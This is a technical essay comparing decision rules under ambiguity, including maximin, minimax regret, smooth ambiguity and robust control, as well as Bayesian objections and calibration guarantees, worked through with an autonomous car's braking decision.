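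In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) prefer minimax regret to maximin because planning for the worst case, as maximin requires, can make evidence useless. Their decision-maker starts with even odds between two possibilities and receives a signal that could be anything from worthless to perfect. Under maximin, she plans for a worthless signal and ignores it. Under minimax regret, with squared error as the measure of regret, a single signal raises her belief in the possibility it supports from 50% to 75%, midway between the correct beliefs for a worthless signal (50%) and a perfect one (100%).

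The drawback of this protection is that the decision-maker draws weaker conclusions from a large number of signals than someone who knows how reliable they are. If the signals are at all informative, she eventually learns the truth, but her error shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of signals instead of with the number itself.

### Combining the worst case with something else

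Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker could weigh the worst case against the best. Applied to expected losses, his rule selects the action with the smallest value of

α × (highest expected loss) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected loss),

where α, between 0 and 1, is the decision-maker's degree of pessimism. The car brakes if L + α(U − L) is above 1%. For 0.1% to 1.5% this requires an α above 0.64, and for 0.1% to 3% an α above 0.31. Setting α to 1 gives maximin expected utility. Setting it to one half gives the midpoint, so in this model it agrees with minimax regret without randomising.

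Hurwicz's original version weighted outcomes instead of expected losses. The worst outcome of proceeding is a loss of 100 and the best is 0, so the car would brake whenever α exceeded 1%. Here α takes the place of the missing probability, and the designer has to choose it without evidence about the object.

Ellsberg proposed a related compromise in 1961 that keeps the point estimate. It gives weight ρ, which reflects confidence in the estimate, to the expected loss under that estimate, and weight 1 − ρ to the worst-case expected loss. With an estimate of 0.5% and a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, the car brakes if ρ is below 0.5. If the upper end of the range is 3%, it brakes if ρ is below 0.8.

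The philosopher Isaac Levi used caution only to choose among actions that the probabilities leave open. Under the rule that he proposed in 1974, an action a is admissible if there is some p in P for which

E_p[loss(a)] ≤ E_p[loss(b)] for every available action b.

Under Levi's rule, if several actions are admissible, the decision-maker picks the one with the least bad worst case. When the car's range of probabilities includes values on both sides of 1%, proceeding and braking are both admissible, and the car brakes because braking has the less bad worst case. Maximin expected utility gives the same result for these two actions.

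They can give different results when there is a third action. Suppose an object is about to move left or right, and the car can pass on either side or stop. Passing on the side the object moves to has a loss of 10, passing on the other side has no loss, and stopping has a loss of 6 because traffic is close behind. The probability that the object moves left is between 30% and 70%.

Passing on either side has an expected loss of up to 7, so the car would stop under maximin expected utility. Levi's rule excludes stopping because it is never the best action: whatever the probability, one of the two sides has an expected loss of 5 or less. A fair coin toss between the sides has an expected loss of 5 at every probability. If the car could randomise, it would choose the coin toss under both rules, provided Levi's test of security uses expected losses.

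### The smooth ambiguity model

None of the rules so far uses opinions about which probabilities in the set are more plausible. The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, puts weights on them, as the designer did in the first section. It selects the action with the highest value of

E_μ[ φ( E_p[u] ) ],

where u is the utility of an outcome, μ is the set of weights on the candidate probabilities, and φ is an increasing function. The decision-maker first works out the expected utility of an action under each candidate probability, then applies φ to each result, and finally averages the results using the weights.

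If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility with the mean probability. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as utility rises, a model that predicts bad results has more influence than its weight alone would give it. The decision-maker then dislikes a wider spread of expected utilities even when their mean is unchanged, which is how Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion is separate from risk aversion, which depends on the shape of u.

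One convenient choice is the exponential function φ(x) = −(1/a) × e^(−ax), where a larger a means stronger aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues show that, apart from a straight line, only an exponential φ keeps every choice the same when the utility of all outcomes rises or falls by the same amount. With utility equal to minus the loss, the rule assigns each action an equivalent loss, which is the sure loss that the decision-maker would regard as equally bad:

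equivalent loss = (1/a) × ln( Σ w_i × e^(a × loss_i) ),

where w_i is the weight on candidate i and loss_i is the action's expected loss if candidate i is right.

Suppose the designer puts 95% weight on a probability of 0.5% and 5% weight on a probability of 5%. The expected loss of proceeding is 0.5 under the first figure and 5 under the second. The mean is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.725, so the car proceeds under expected utility. With an aversion of a = 0.5, the calculation is

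0.95 × e^0.25 + 0.05 × e^2.5 = 1.220 + 0.609 = 1.829,

and the equivalent loss is ln(1.829)/0.5, or about 1.21. Braking has a loss of 1 under both figures, so its equivalent loss is also 1, and the car brakes. With a = 0.1, the equivalent loss of proceeding is only about 0.78 and the car proceeds. The decision changes at an aversion of about 0.35.

For small values of a, the equivalent loss is roughly the mean plus a/2 times the variance of the expected losses across the candidates. That variance is 0.96, so at a = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.773, close to the exact 0.780. In this model, the spread of the candidate probabilities raises the equivalent loss of proceeding, even though it does not change the mean and the car cannot learn more before acting.

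As *a* increases without limit, the equivalent loss of proceeding approaches 5, its expected loss under the worse candidate. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, in general, their model approaches maximin expected utility as aversion becomes extreme. At that limit the weights no longer matter, so a candidate with a weight of 0.001% counts as much as one with a weight of 5%.

They see it as an advantage that their model separates beliefs from attitudes. If one engineer uses a range up to 1.5% and another uses a range up to 3% with the same data, maximin expected utility doesn't show whether the second engineer thinks the evidence is weaker or wants more protection. In the smooth model, a difference in how they judge the evidence would appear in the weights, and a difference in how much protection they want would appear in φ.

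With the exponential form, multiplying every loss by the same factor can change the decision, because a is measured per unit of loss. If a designer who uses a = 0.1 switches to units a tenth as large, every recorded loss becomes ten times larger. Proceeding then has expected losses of 5 and 50 instead of 0.5 and 5, and braking has a loss of 10. Unless she also divides a by 10, the equivalent loss of proceeding is about 22, so the car brakes instead of proceeding.

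### The penalised worst case

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent approached the problem from robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with controllers that still work when the model behind them is slightly wrong. In *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), they kept the search for the worst distribution but penalised each one for its distance from a reference distribution q. In terms of losses, the rule selects the action with the smallest value of

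max over p of { E_p[loss(a)] − θ × R(p‖q) },

where R is relative entropy and θ sets the size of the penalty.

Strzalecki interprets q as the decision-maker's best guess and θ as the degree of trust in it. Distributions farther from q are less plausible, so they affect the choice only if they imply greater losses. As θ grows, the worst case moves back towards q, and when θ is infinite the rule becomes expected utility. Strzalecki also places the rule within a wider family that allows any penalty for departing from q. If the penalty is zero inside a chosen set and infinite outside it, the rule is maximin expected utility. In Strzalecki's rule, the penalty instead rises gradually with distance from q, so there is no sharp boundary between the distributions that are considered and those that are excluded.

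The penalty can also apply to the weights on candidate models, leaving the probabilities within each model alone. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show that the result is the smooth rule with an exponential φ. Let ŵ_i be the designer's own weights, and let w_i be any other weights. The penalised loss is

Σ w_i × loss_i − θ × Σ w_i × ln(w_i/ŵ_i).

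Now define Z = Σ ŵ_i × e^(loss_i/θ) and a set of tilted weights w*_i = ŵ_i × e^(loss_i/θ)/Z. Substituting these into the penalised loss turns it into

θ × ln Z − θ × R(w‖w*).

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of weights are the same. The maximum is therefore θ × ln Z, which is the equivalent loss from the smooth model with a = 1/θ.

For the designer's two candidates, an aversion of 0.5 corresponds to θ = 2. The tilted weight on the 5% figure is 0.609/1.829, or about 33%, up from her original 5%. Under the tilted weights, the mean loss of proceeding is 2.00, and subtracting the penalty of 0.79 for moving that far from her original weights leaves 1.21, as before. With an aversion of 0.1, θ is 10 and the weight on the 5% figure rises only to 7.6%. The designer can use these weights to judge whether a given aversion is reasonable. Choosing a = 0.5 means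 guarding against the possibility that the 5% figure, which she gives a 5% chance of being correct, has about a one in three chance.

θ has a different meaning in Hansen and Sargent's original rule, which penalises changes to the distribution of outcomes. If the designer used her mean of 0.725% as the reference probability of a person and kept θ at 2, the equivalent loss of proceeding would be about 90. The possible loss of 100 is so large relative to θ that the penalty would hardly limit the worst case. A value of θ that suits one version of the rule, or one application, may not suit another.

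Hansen and Miao find a similar problem with decisions over short periods. A decision that covers less time affects utility less, but the penalty for changing the weights stays the same. With a fixed θ, the adjustment for doubt therefore disappears as the periods shrink, so they propose reducing θ in proportion to the length of the period. Suppose the car reconsiders so often that each decision carries a hundredth of the losses in the table. With θ fixed at 2, proceeding would have an equivalent loss of 0.0073 and braking a loss of 0.01, so the car would proceed. Reducing θ to 0.02 would restore the decision to brake.

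### Inputs and the size of the set

A probability interval is enough to apply only some of the rules. Distributionally robust optimisation also needs a ball, meaning a set of distributions close to a reference distribution. The table below assumes a ball in which the highest probability equals the upper end of the interval.

| Rule | Inputs besides the losses | 0.1% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
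| Wald's maximin | A list of possible outcomes | Brake | Brake |
| Maximin expected utility | An ambiguity set | Brake | Brake |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | A reference distribution, a distance and a radius | Brake | Brake |
| Minimax regret | An ambiguity set | Proceed | Brake |
| Minimax regret with randomising | An ambiguity set | Brake 36% of the time | Brake 69% of the time |
| Hurwicz's rule | An ambiguity set and a degree of pessimism α | Brake if α > 0.64 | Brake if α > 0.31 |
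| Levi's rule | An ambiguity set and a measure of security | Brake | Brake |
| Smooth ambiguity model | Weights on the candidate probabilities and a function φ | Depends on the weights and φ | Depends on the weights and φ |
| Penalised worst case | A reference distribution and a penalty θ | Depends on the reference and θ | Depends on the reference and θ |

A designer who can defend a choice of weights could use ordinary expected utility, while the smooth model requires those weights and a degree of aversion as well. Rules that need only a set, without weights, require less information, but they do not discount the extreme members of the set, for which the evidence is usually weakest. All of these rules rely on a list of possibilities that someone has drawn up in advance. Manski points out that decision theory deals with known unknowns and does not cover possibilities that the decision-maker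 has failed to imagine.

Even when the designer assigns weights to the candidate probabilities, one unlikely scenario can decide the choice if the smooth rule combines strong aversion with the exponential function. Suppose she moves 0.1% of the weight from the lowest probability to a new candidate of 20%. The mean loss of proceeding rises only from 0.725 to about 0.74. The highest expected loss, which determines the choice under maximin expected utility, rises from 5 to 20. Under the smooth rule, the equivalent loss rises from 0.78 to 0.84 with an aversion of 0.1, but from 1.21 to 6.3 with an aversion of 0.5.

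*Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, by Hansen and Sargent, proposes using detection error probabilities to decide how much error to guard against. These measure how often a statistical test on the available data would mistake one model for another. With records of 200 similar objects, a test that picks whichever of 0.5% and 1.5% fits better would be wrong about 23% of the time, averaged over the two cases, so the designer would have good reason to keep 1.5% in her set. With 2,000 records, the test would be wrong about 1% of the time, and she could reasonably leave 1.5% out. She would still have to choose how low the test's error rate must be before she excludes a probability.

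That decision can matter more than the choice of rule. In the previous section, k clean passes through a spot narrowed the crash probability to between zero and 1 − α^(1/k), where α set the standard for excluding a value (this is not Hurwicz's α). Suppose the car can avoid the spot by taking a detour, again with a break-even probability of 1%. How many clean passes the car needs before it stops taking the detour depends on both the rule and α.

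| | α = 5% | α = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | 299 passes | 69 passes |
| Minimax regret without randomising | 149 passes | 35 passes |

Switching from maximin expected utility to minimax regret roughly halves the number of passes. Relaxing α from 5% to 50% cuts the number to less than a quarter.

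## Whether doubt about a probability should change the choice

The second car in the first section had a probability range of 0.1% to 5%, with an average of 0.8% under its designer's weights. It should proceed under expected utility but brake under maximin expected utility, minimax regret and Levi's rule. Bayesian decision theorists hold that a rational person has a single probability for every event and updates it by Bayes' rule, so they think braking would be a mistake. Their opponents think the car shouldn't rely so heavily on the 0.8% average.

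### The Bayesian argument

As the first section showed, only the weighted mean of the candidate probabilities affects the expected loss. So in a single choice with no chance to learn more, two designers with the same mean expect the same loss, even if one doubts her figures more than the other does.

This doesn't show that a designer must have weights. Leonard Savage supplied that argument in 1954, starting from preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. As *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) recounts, anyone whose preferences meet his conditions ranks acts by expected utility under a single subjective probability.

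Ambiguity aversion violates the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome whenever some event happens, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. The usual choices in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn violate it because people change which of two bets they prefer when both are altered to also pay out on a yellow ball.

Savage himself once broke the principle in a puzzle set by the French economist Maurice Allais, then decided he had made an error and changed his answer. But Ellsberg reported that some people thought carefully about his urns and kept their choices.

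### When the evidence supports no single probability

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that choosing a prior (an initial probability) is arbitrary when there is no information to base it on, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. The second car's decision depends on this choice. Spreading the weight evenly over its range gives a mean of 2.55%. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the probability, so that 0.1% to 1% gets the same weight as 0.5% to 5%, gives about 1.25%. The car should brake under either of these priors and proceed under the designer's own weights, yet all three satisfy Savage's conditions.

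Gilboa and colleagues also find the axioms more convincing when the list of possible states comes naturally from the problem than when a theorist has constructed it. "Person" and "not a person" make a natural list, but a designer would have to construct a list of every way in which a neural network might be wrong, and would have little basis for assigning probabilities to its entries. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler add in *Rationality of belief* (2012) that the Bayesian approach cannot explain where a prior comes from when the prior covers everything that might happen.

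A Bayesian can answer that the designer has to act anyway, and that any single choice between these two actions implies something about the probability. If the car brakes, it behaves as if the probability were above 1%, even if the designer refuses to name one. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, show that the same holds for whole policies, since under standard conditions a minimax policy is also a Bayesian policy for some "least favourable" prior. But this prior depends on the losses and the available actions. The designer would need a different one if the car could also swerve, so the prior doesn't describe what she believes about the object.

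### Plans that reverse after learning

Ambiguity aversion can also lead people to abandon their plans. Suppose a woman who follows maximin expected utility bets on "black or yellow", which has a known two-thirds chance of winning. Someone draws a ball and tells her it isn't yellow. She can now keep her bet on black or switch to red.

If the urn holds B black balls, the chance of black is now B/(30 + B), which lies between 0 and two thirds. The chance of red lies between one third and 1. Red has the better worst case, so she switches to red. But if she switches whenever the ball isn't yellow, she has in effect bet on "red or yellow", which she rejected at the start.

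A rule that never produces such reversals is dynamically consistent. Among people who meet Savage's other conditions, only those who update by Bayes' rule are dynamically consistent. That is a strong argument for Bayesian updating, but according to *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), dynamic consistency shows only that a person updates as a Bayesian would under some view of how the signals arise, and that view may be wrong. For example, an engineer who wrongly trusts a broken sensor can still carry out every plan exactly as she made it.

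The woman can avoid the reversal by committing to black in advance and refusing to reconsider, or by foreseeing that she would switch to red and choosing "red or yellow" from the start. Lim and Park develop the second approach into a general rule, which evaluates the worst case separately for each set of data that might arrive, then averages the results using the designer's probabilities for the data. The resulting plans are consistent, but in the urn example the woman has to give up the bet with the known chance.

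Engineers can cause another kind of reversal when they estimate a new ambiguity set from each batch of data. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) gives an example with two states, high and low. The probability of high starts between 30% and 70%, and then a signal that is right 80% of the time points to high. A bet pays 1 if the state is high and loses 1 if it is low, while a safe option pays 0.3.

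Updating every probability in the range by Bayes' rule gives 63% to 90%. The worst-case value of the bet is then 2 × 0.632 − 1, or about 0.26, so the plan is to take the safe option. But the central estimate has moved from 50% to 80%. If the engineers draw a new range of 70% to 90% around it, the worst-case value is 0.40 and they take the bet, even though their preferences haven't changed and nobody has misapplied Bayes' rule.

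Yanç proves that if evidence can move beliefs in every direction, including by arbitrarily small amounts, no method of rebuilding ambiguity sets can both narrow them to the truth and always agree with the updated versions of earlier sets. In that case, a team that wants its ranges to narrow will sometimes have to overturn its earlier plans.

### Refusing free information

In the urn example, the woman would do better by her own standard if nobody told her whether the ball was yellow. Her worst-case expected winnings are $66.67 if she isn't told and $33.33 if she is, because she knows that she would switch bets. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $33.33 to stay uninformed. A Bayesian never has a reason to do this, because free information cannot raise the expected loss of someone who updates by Bayes' rule and can ignore what she learns, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967.

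Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) make this objection central to *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept avoiding information or being swayed by irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would call irrational. The woman who commits to black has a problem similar to the sunk-cost one, because she sticks with black for a prize she would have won on a yellow ball, when she already knows the ball isn't yellow.

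In their defence, published in the same volume of *Economics and Philosophy* as this critique, Gilboa and colleagues argue that rationality requires a compromise between internal coherence and justification, much as people compromise in moral dilemmas. A person's choices are coherent if they fit together, and justified if her evidence supports them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples show a loss of coherence, while the three sets of weights for the second car show that coherent choices can lack justification. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

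Sometimes a range gets wider whatever the new evidence turns out to be. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in general in 1993. Suppose engineers know from long records that the probability of a person in a certain kind of scene is exactly 0.8%. The car has a second sensor whose output is either "person" or "not a person", but a software update may have swapped the two labels. The engineers know only that the chance r of a correct output is between 10% and 90%. If the output is "person", Bayes' rule gives

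0.008r / (0.008r + 0.992(1 − r)),

which runs from 0.09% at r = 10% to 6.8% at r = 90%. If the output is "not a person", the range is the same with the ends reversed. An exact 0.8% has turned into 0.09% to 6.8% either way.

The car proceeds without the sensor, with an expected loss of 0.8, but maximin expected utility makes it brake whatever the sensor's output, at a loss of 1. Under this rule, the engineers should therefore accept an added loss of up to 0.2 per scene to keep the sensor switched off. Minimax regret has the same problem if the car applies it after each output, because the midpoint of the new range is about 3.4%, which is high enough that the car brakes.

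The wider range isn't a mistake in itself. At any given r, the two possible results still average 0.8% when weighted by how often each output occurs. The sensor's output matters to the car only in combination with r, which nobody knows. The trouble comes from applying the worst case after the output, because the car then fears a mislabelled sensor after "not a person" and a correct one after "person". These fears cannot both be right. If the engineers choose a whole policy beforehand, they have to use the same r for both outputs:

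| Policy | Expected loss if r = 10% | Expected loss if r = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always brake | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brake if the output is "person" | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| Brake if the output is "not a person" | 0.19 | 1.61 |

Always proceeding has the lowest worst-case loss, so a car that minimizes that loss ignores the sensor. The sensor then does no harm but also gives no benefit. Engineers could soon make it useful by comparing some of its past outputs with what the objects turned out to be.

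### Remote possibilities

The economist John Harsanyi made another argument against maximin in 1975. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let an extremely unlikely event alone determine the choice, and noted that someone who always followed maximin could never cross a street.

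The objection is decisive against Wald's version, which uses no probabilities and would make the car brake at one chance in a million. It is weaker against maximin expected utility, because the car proceeds if the evidence puts the whole range of probabilities below 1%. But it still applies when the range includes an extreme probability with little support. In the previous section, adding a candidate of 20% with a weight of only 0.1% raised the highest expected loss from 5 to 20. A defender of the rule has to say what evidence a probability needs before it enters the set, because the rule doesn't specify this.

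Levi's rule sometimes prevents excessive caution, but not when the car can only proceed or brake. In that case, a single candidate probability above 1%, even a remote one, is enough to make the car brake.

### Which rules still learn

A rule that starts out cautious may be acceptable if it responds to evidence. Maximin can fail to respond because it ignores data that might be worthless. According to Che and colleagues, recent work on learning under maximin avoids this by assuming that every signal carries at least some minimum of information. In this work, Frick, Iijima and Ishii find that the decision-maker eventually learns the truth, while Reshidi and co-authors find that she doesn't, because the worst case can involve a different quality of signal for each sample she might see.

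Minimax regret doesn't need that minimum, but it leads to slower learning, as described in the previous section. Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time. By Che and colleagues' formulas, ignoring constant factors, the average squared error after n signals shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.020n) for someone who knows this accuracy, and like e^(−0.64√n) for someone who uses minimax regret. After 10,000 signals the second expression is about 10^(−28), so the slower rate hardly matters in practice.

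This holds for signals of fixed quality. If an imagined adversary weakens the signals in proportion to 1/√n as their number n grows, the regret never falls to zero. With few signals, the decision-maker may also draw stronger conclusions than someone who knows their quality, so she doesn't always err on the side of caution.

More data do not resolve every kind of doubt. *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) considers signals with unknown and varying amounts of noise. A decision-maker who averages the signals before updating eventually learns the true value if they are all centred on it, but she can remain unsure forever if their centre is also in doubt. A million camera images would reveal how often a random error occurs, but they would reveal a bias that affects every image only if someone also checked what the objects were.

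Lim and Park raise a different problem for minimax regret. A policy with the best guarantee before the data arrive can be a poor guide afterwards. Their example, which builds on one by the econometrician Jörg Stoye, is a trial that assigns patients to two treatments by coin toss. In the trial, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on the old treatment and 99 of 100 recover on the new one, but the minimax-regret policy recommends the old treatment.

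The policy subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number who recovered, and chooses the treatment with the larger result. The old treatment gets 550 − 500 = 50 and the new one gets 99 − 50 = 49, so the policy chooses the old one. Lim and Park calculate that every prior that could justify this choice puts the difference between the treatments at about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error below 2.

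Fair coin tosses would practically never split 1,100 patients so unevenly, and the policy minimises regret averaged over all the data that might occur, so a terrible choice in such a rare case barely raises the average. But the problem also arises in less unusual cases. In simulated trials of 1,000 patients, Lim and Park found that the policy sometimes kept the old treatment when an ordinary significance test favoured the new one, particularly when recovery rates were close to 0 or 100%.

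A policy of this kind can also discard relevant evidence completely. In another of their examples, two studies estimate the benefit of a measure, each with a standard error of 1. The first finds a benefit of 5 and the second a loss of 0.05. The true benefit in the target population may differ by up to 2 from that in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from that in the second's. A cautious reading of the first study subtracts 1.96 for sampling error and 2 for the difference between populations, which still leaves a benefit of 1.04. Yet the minimax-regret policy uses only the second study and rejects the measure.

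The designer can avoid both mistakes by first using the data to build a range that they support, and only then applying minimax regret within it, as the previous section did with the car. In the trial, the new treatment would be better under every plausible pair of recovery rates. She loses the guarantee over all possible data, but she can defend her choice with the data she has.

### The precautionary principle

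Environmental law has a similar debate, in which the Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 went further. It called for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Neither document is precise enough to use as a decision rule.

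In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson tried to make the principle precise and concluded that it was incoherent. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates his proofs with weaker assumptions. One version of the principle ranks actions only by their chance of a fatal outcome. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 1% chance of killing two people and a 0.5% chance of killing one, while another has a 0.5% chance of killing two and a 1% chance of killing one. Both have a 1.5% chance of a fatal outcome, so this version ranks them equally. But the second manoeuvre is better if making the worse outcome less likely is an improvement.

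A supporter can avoid this problem by dropping the claim that the two are equal. Peterson's weaker version rules out an action only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, neither chance is negligible, and the catastrophes are equally bad. But this version conflicts with the idea that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify a slightly higher risk of disaster. Stewart shows that accepting a single trade of this kind is enough to produce a contradiction. Letting a car travel at 30 miles per hour where 20 would be safer is probably such a trade.

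Thomas Boyer-Kassem and Daniel Steel objected that Peterson's original proof compares fatal and non-fatal outcomes too freely, and Steel doubted that anyone could say how much benefit exactly offsets a given risk. Stewart's version requires neither an exact offset nor a common scale of value. It leaves the principle a smaller role, in which a decision-maker, following Levi, would weigh costs and benefits first and use worst cases only to choose among the remaining actions. Paul Bartha and his co-authors would instead avoid catastrophe first and then weigh ordinary costs and benefits.

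Katie Steele responded, also in 2006, by no longer treating the principle as a decision rule. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, reports that she suggested it might instead be advice to survey options thoroughly and to give weight to fairness within and between generations. Sprenger replies that a thorough survey is good practice in almost any decision, and that the principle is more about how to pursue goals under uncertainty than about which goals to have.

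He would apply precaution to building and using models. An action that might be hazardous is cautious enough if several models with different structures all indicate that the hazard is negligible. For example, a car might proceed only if a camera model and a radar model both estimate the probability that a person is ahead at below 1%. This adds protection only if the models don't make the same mistakes.

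When there is only one model, Sprenger recommends checking how wrong its inputs could be before the choice fails. In his example, conservationists in the 1980s compared options for the Sumatran rhino by expected utility, using experts' probabilities. They chose captive breeding, with disastrous results. The small captive population was especially vulnerable to accidents, so underestimating that risk could make captive breeding the wrong choice. A later analysis looked for the option that could tolerate the largest errors in the estimates and still meet a minimum standard.

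The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including inaction, because each carries some risk. Braking can cause a rear-end collision, and withholding a drug can let a patient die. He argues that people apply the principle only by overlooking some risks. Sprenger makes a similar point about new medicines, noting that nobody can rule out all their harmful effects in advance.

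The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered in 2006 by limiting the principle to cases where maximin is reasonable, using conditions taken from John Rawls. Under these conditions, the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious action guarantees, and can hardly accept some of the outcomes that the alternatives could bring. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes Harsanyi's more fanciful cases.

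A car approaching an unfamiliar shape on an empty road meets all four conditions for maximin. If a lorry is close behind, braking no longer guarantees a tolerable outcome, so the case for maximin fails. It also fails when the scene is familiar and the risk is well measured, and the designer should then compare expected losses.

### One choice and a million

These objections change in strength when the same choice is made many times. Suppose a fleet meets a million separate scenes like the second car's and proceeds in all of them. If the true probability is 0.8%, the total loss is about 800,000, and chance alone moves it by only about 1%. But the true probability could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, so the total could be anywhere from 100,000 to 5 million. Braking every time would bring a total loss of 1 million. The doubt doesn't average out, because a model that misjudges the probability for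 this kind of scene misjudges it in every such scene.

The sure-thing argument is therefore weaker against a cautious fleet. A regulator may prefer a certain loss of 1 million to a gamble whose loss averages 800,000 but could reach 5 million. This preference is ordinary risk aversion about the total loss, and it satisfies all of Savage's conditions. This reason for caution no longer applies if each injury counts the same regardless of how many others occur, because then only the average total matters.

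The argument from missing evidence also weakens once outcomes are known. If a million checked scenes contained 8,000 people, sampling error would leave a range of only about 0.78% to 0.82%, and the car would proceed in similar scenes under every rule that uses the range. Continuing to brake because of the original 5% would add losses of 200,000 per million scenes for no benefit.

Harsanyi's and Sunstein's objections become more serious when the decision is repeated. One unnecessary stop is a minor nuisance, but a car that plans for remote possibilities in every scene will hardly move. The small risk that braking creates also adds up to a predictable number of collisions. Refusing information is equally harmful at this scale. A fleet that brakes because of an unchecked sensor loses 0.2 in every scene, even though checking its own records could show whether the labels are swapped.

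Plan reversals matter less for a car than for a person, because engineers can set the car's policy in advance and the software will follow it. Reversals can still occur between software releases, when the team re-estimates its ranges. Setting the policy in advance also means that no human is there to notice that 99 recoveries out of 100 is better than 550 out of 1,000. A pattern of data that turns up once in 100,000 scenes will occur about ten times in a million, so engineers have to test how the policy handles unusual data as well as how it performs on average.

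## When a calibration guarantee justifies trusting the forecast

In the first section, two cars' models both gave a probability of 0.8%. Engineers had measured the first car's figure over a great many similar scenes, while the second car's figure was an average based on its designer's rough weights. Bayesians and most of their opponents would let the first car proceed, because the evidence shows its forecasts are calibrated. Full calibration is enough to justify acting on a forecast, and so are some weaker guarantees.

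### Full calibration

Of all the objects that a fully calibrated model gives the same probability v of being a person, a share v are people. Proceeding past all of them therefore has an average loss of 100v, while braking has a loss of 1. Because these objects all have the same forecast, a policy that uses only the forecast does best by taking the action with the lower average loss at v. The car takes that action if it acts as if the forecast were true. This holds for every v, so no other rule for choosing actions from forecasts has a lower average loss.

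The argument works for any table of losses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that users can therefore treat a calibrated model as if it gave the best possible probability for every case, although calibration is a much weaker property. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) state the result for policies that use no information about a case except the forecast. They also note that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. If 0.5% of all objects on the road are people, a model that gives every object a 0.5% probability of being a person is calibrated, but a car that relies on it will never brake.

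Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) calculate the loss from miscalibration in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. Suppose a fraction c of the objects given a certain forecast are people. The error causes a loss only if c and the forecast are on opposite sides of the 1% break-even probability, and the car then loses an average of 100 × |c − 1%| per object. For example, if the forecast is 0.5% but 2% of the objects are people, the average loss is 1 per object.

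Engineers can remove this loss by correcting the forecasts. If the true frequency rises with the forecast, they can instead get the same result by moving the cutoff at which the car brakes. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) suggests moving the cutoff in emergency triage. Staff would review past cases and choose the cutoff on the model's stated probability that gives the lowest cost-weighted error, which can compensate for a systematic bias.

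### A limit on the calibration error

Both corrections require engineers to know which way the forecasts are wrong, but sometimes engineers know only that the error is at most some amount α. In *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, Rothblum and Yona (2022) ask which cutoff a yes-or-no decision should use in that case. They define a cutoff's regret as how much worse it does than the best cutoff in hindsight, and look for the cutoff with the smallest worst-case regret over all models and populations for which the error is at most α.

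The answer depends on how α measures the error. Suppose first that it limits the maximum calibration error, so that no forecast differs from the true frequency by more than α. If t is the break-even probability, and both t and α are below 50%, the best cutoff is

- t, if α ≤ t
- 2t − α, if t ≤ α ≤ 2t
- 0, if α ≥ 2t.

For the car, t is 1%. With a maximum error of 1.6 percentage points, the cutoff falls to 2 × 1% − 1.6% = 0.4%, so the car brakes for an object rated at 0.5%. With a cutoff of 1%, it might pass objects rated just under 1% whose true frequency was 2.6%, a regret of 1.6. The lower cutoff limits the true frequency among the objects it passes to 2.0% and the regret to 1.0. Needless braking also has a regret of at most 1.0, because the true frequency cannot be below zero.

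Lower cutoffs have the same worst-case regret of 1.0, even a cutoff of zero, which makes the car brake for everything. The formula gives the highest cutoff with that regret, which results in the least braking.

The midpoint rule from the section on decision rules gives the same answer. A forecast of 0.5% with an error of up to 1.6 points leaves a range of 0 to 2.1%, and the midpoint of 1.05% is above break-even. The midpoint exceeds the forecast only because a probability can't be below zero, which cuts off the lower end of the range. With a maximum error of 0.8 points, the range around a forecast near 1% is symmetrical. The rule therefore leaves the cutoff at 1%, even though an object rated at 0.9% could have a true probability of 1.7%.

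Limiting the expected calibration error (ECE) gives less protection, because it is only an average. An average error of 1.2 points is compatible with an error of 12 points in a tenth of the cases. When α is greater than t, Rothblum and Yona find that the best cutoff is

1 + α − α/t,

or the bottom of the scale if this is negative. With a break-even probability of 1%, the cutoff is still 1% at an α of 1 point but reaches zero at about 1.01 points. For rare hazards the rule is therefore almost all or nothing: a tiny change in the assumed error can switch the car from trusting its forecasts to braking for everything.

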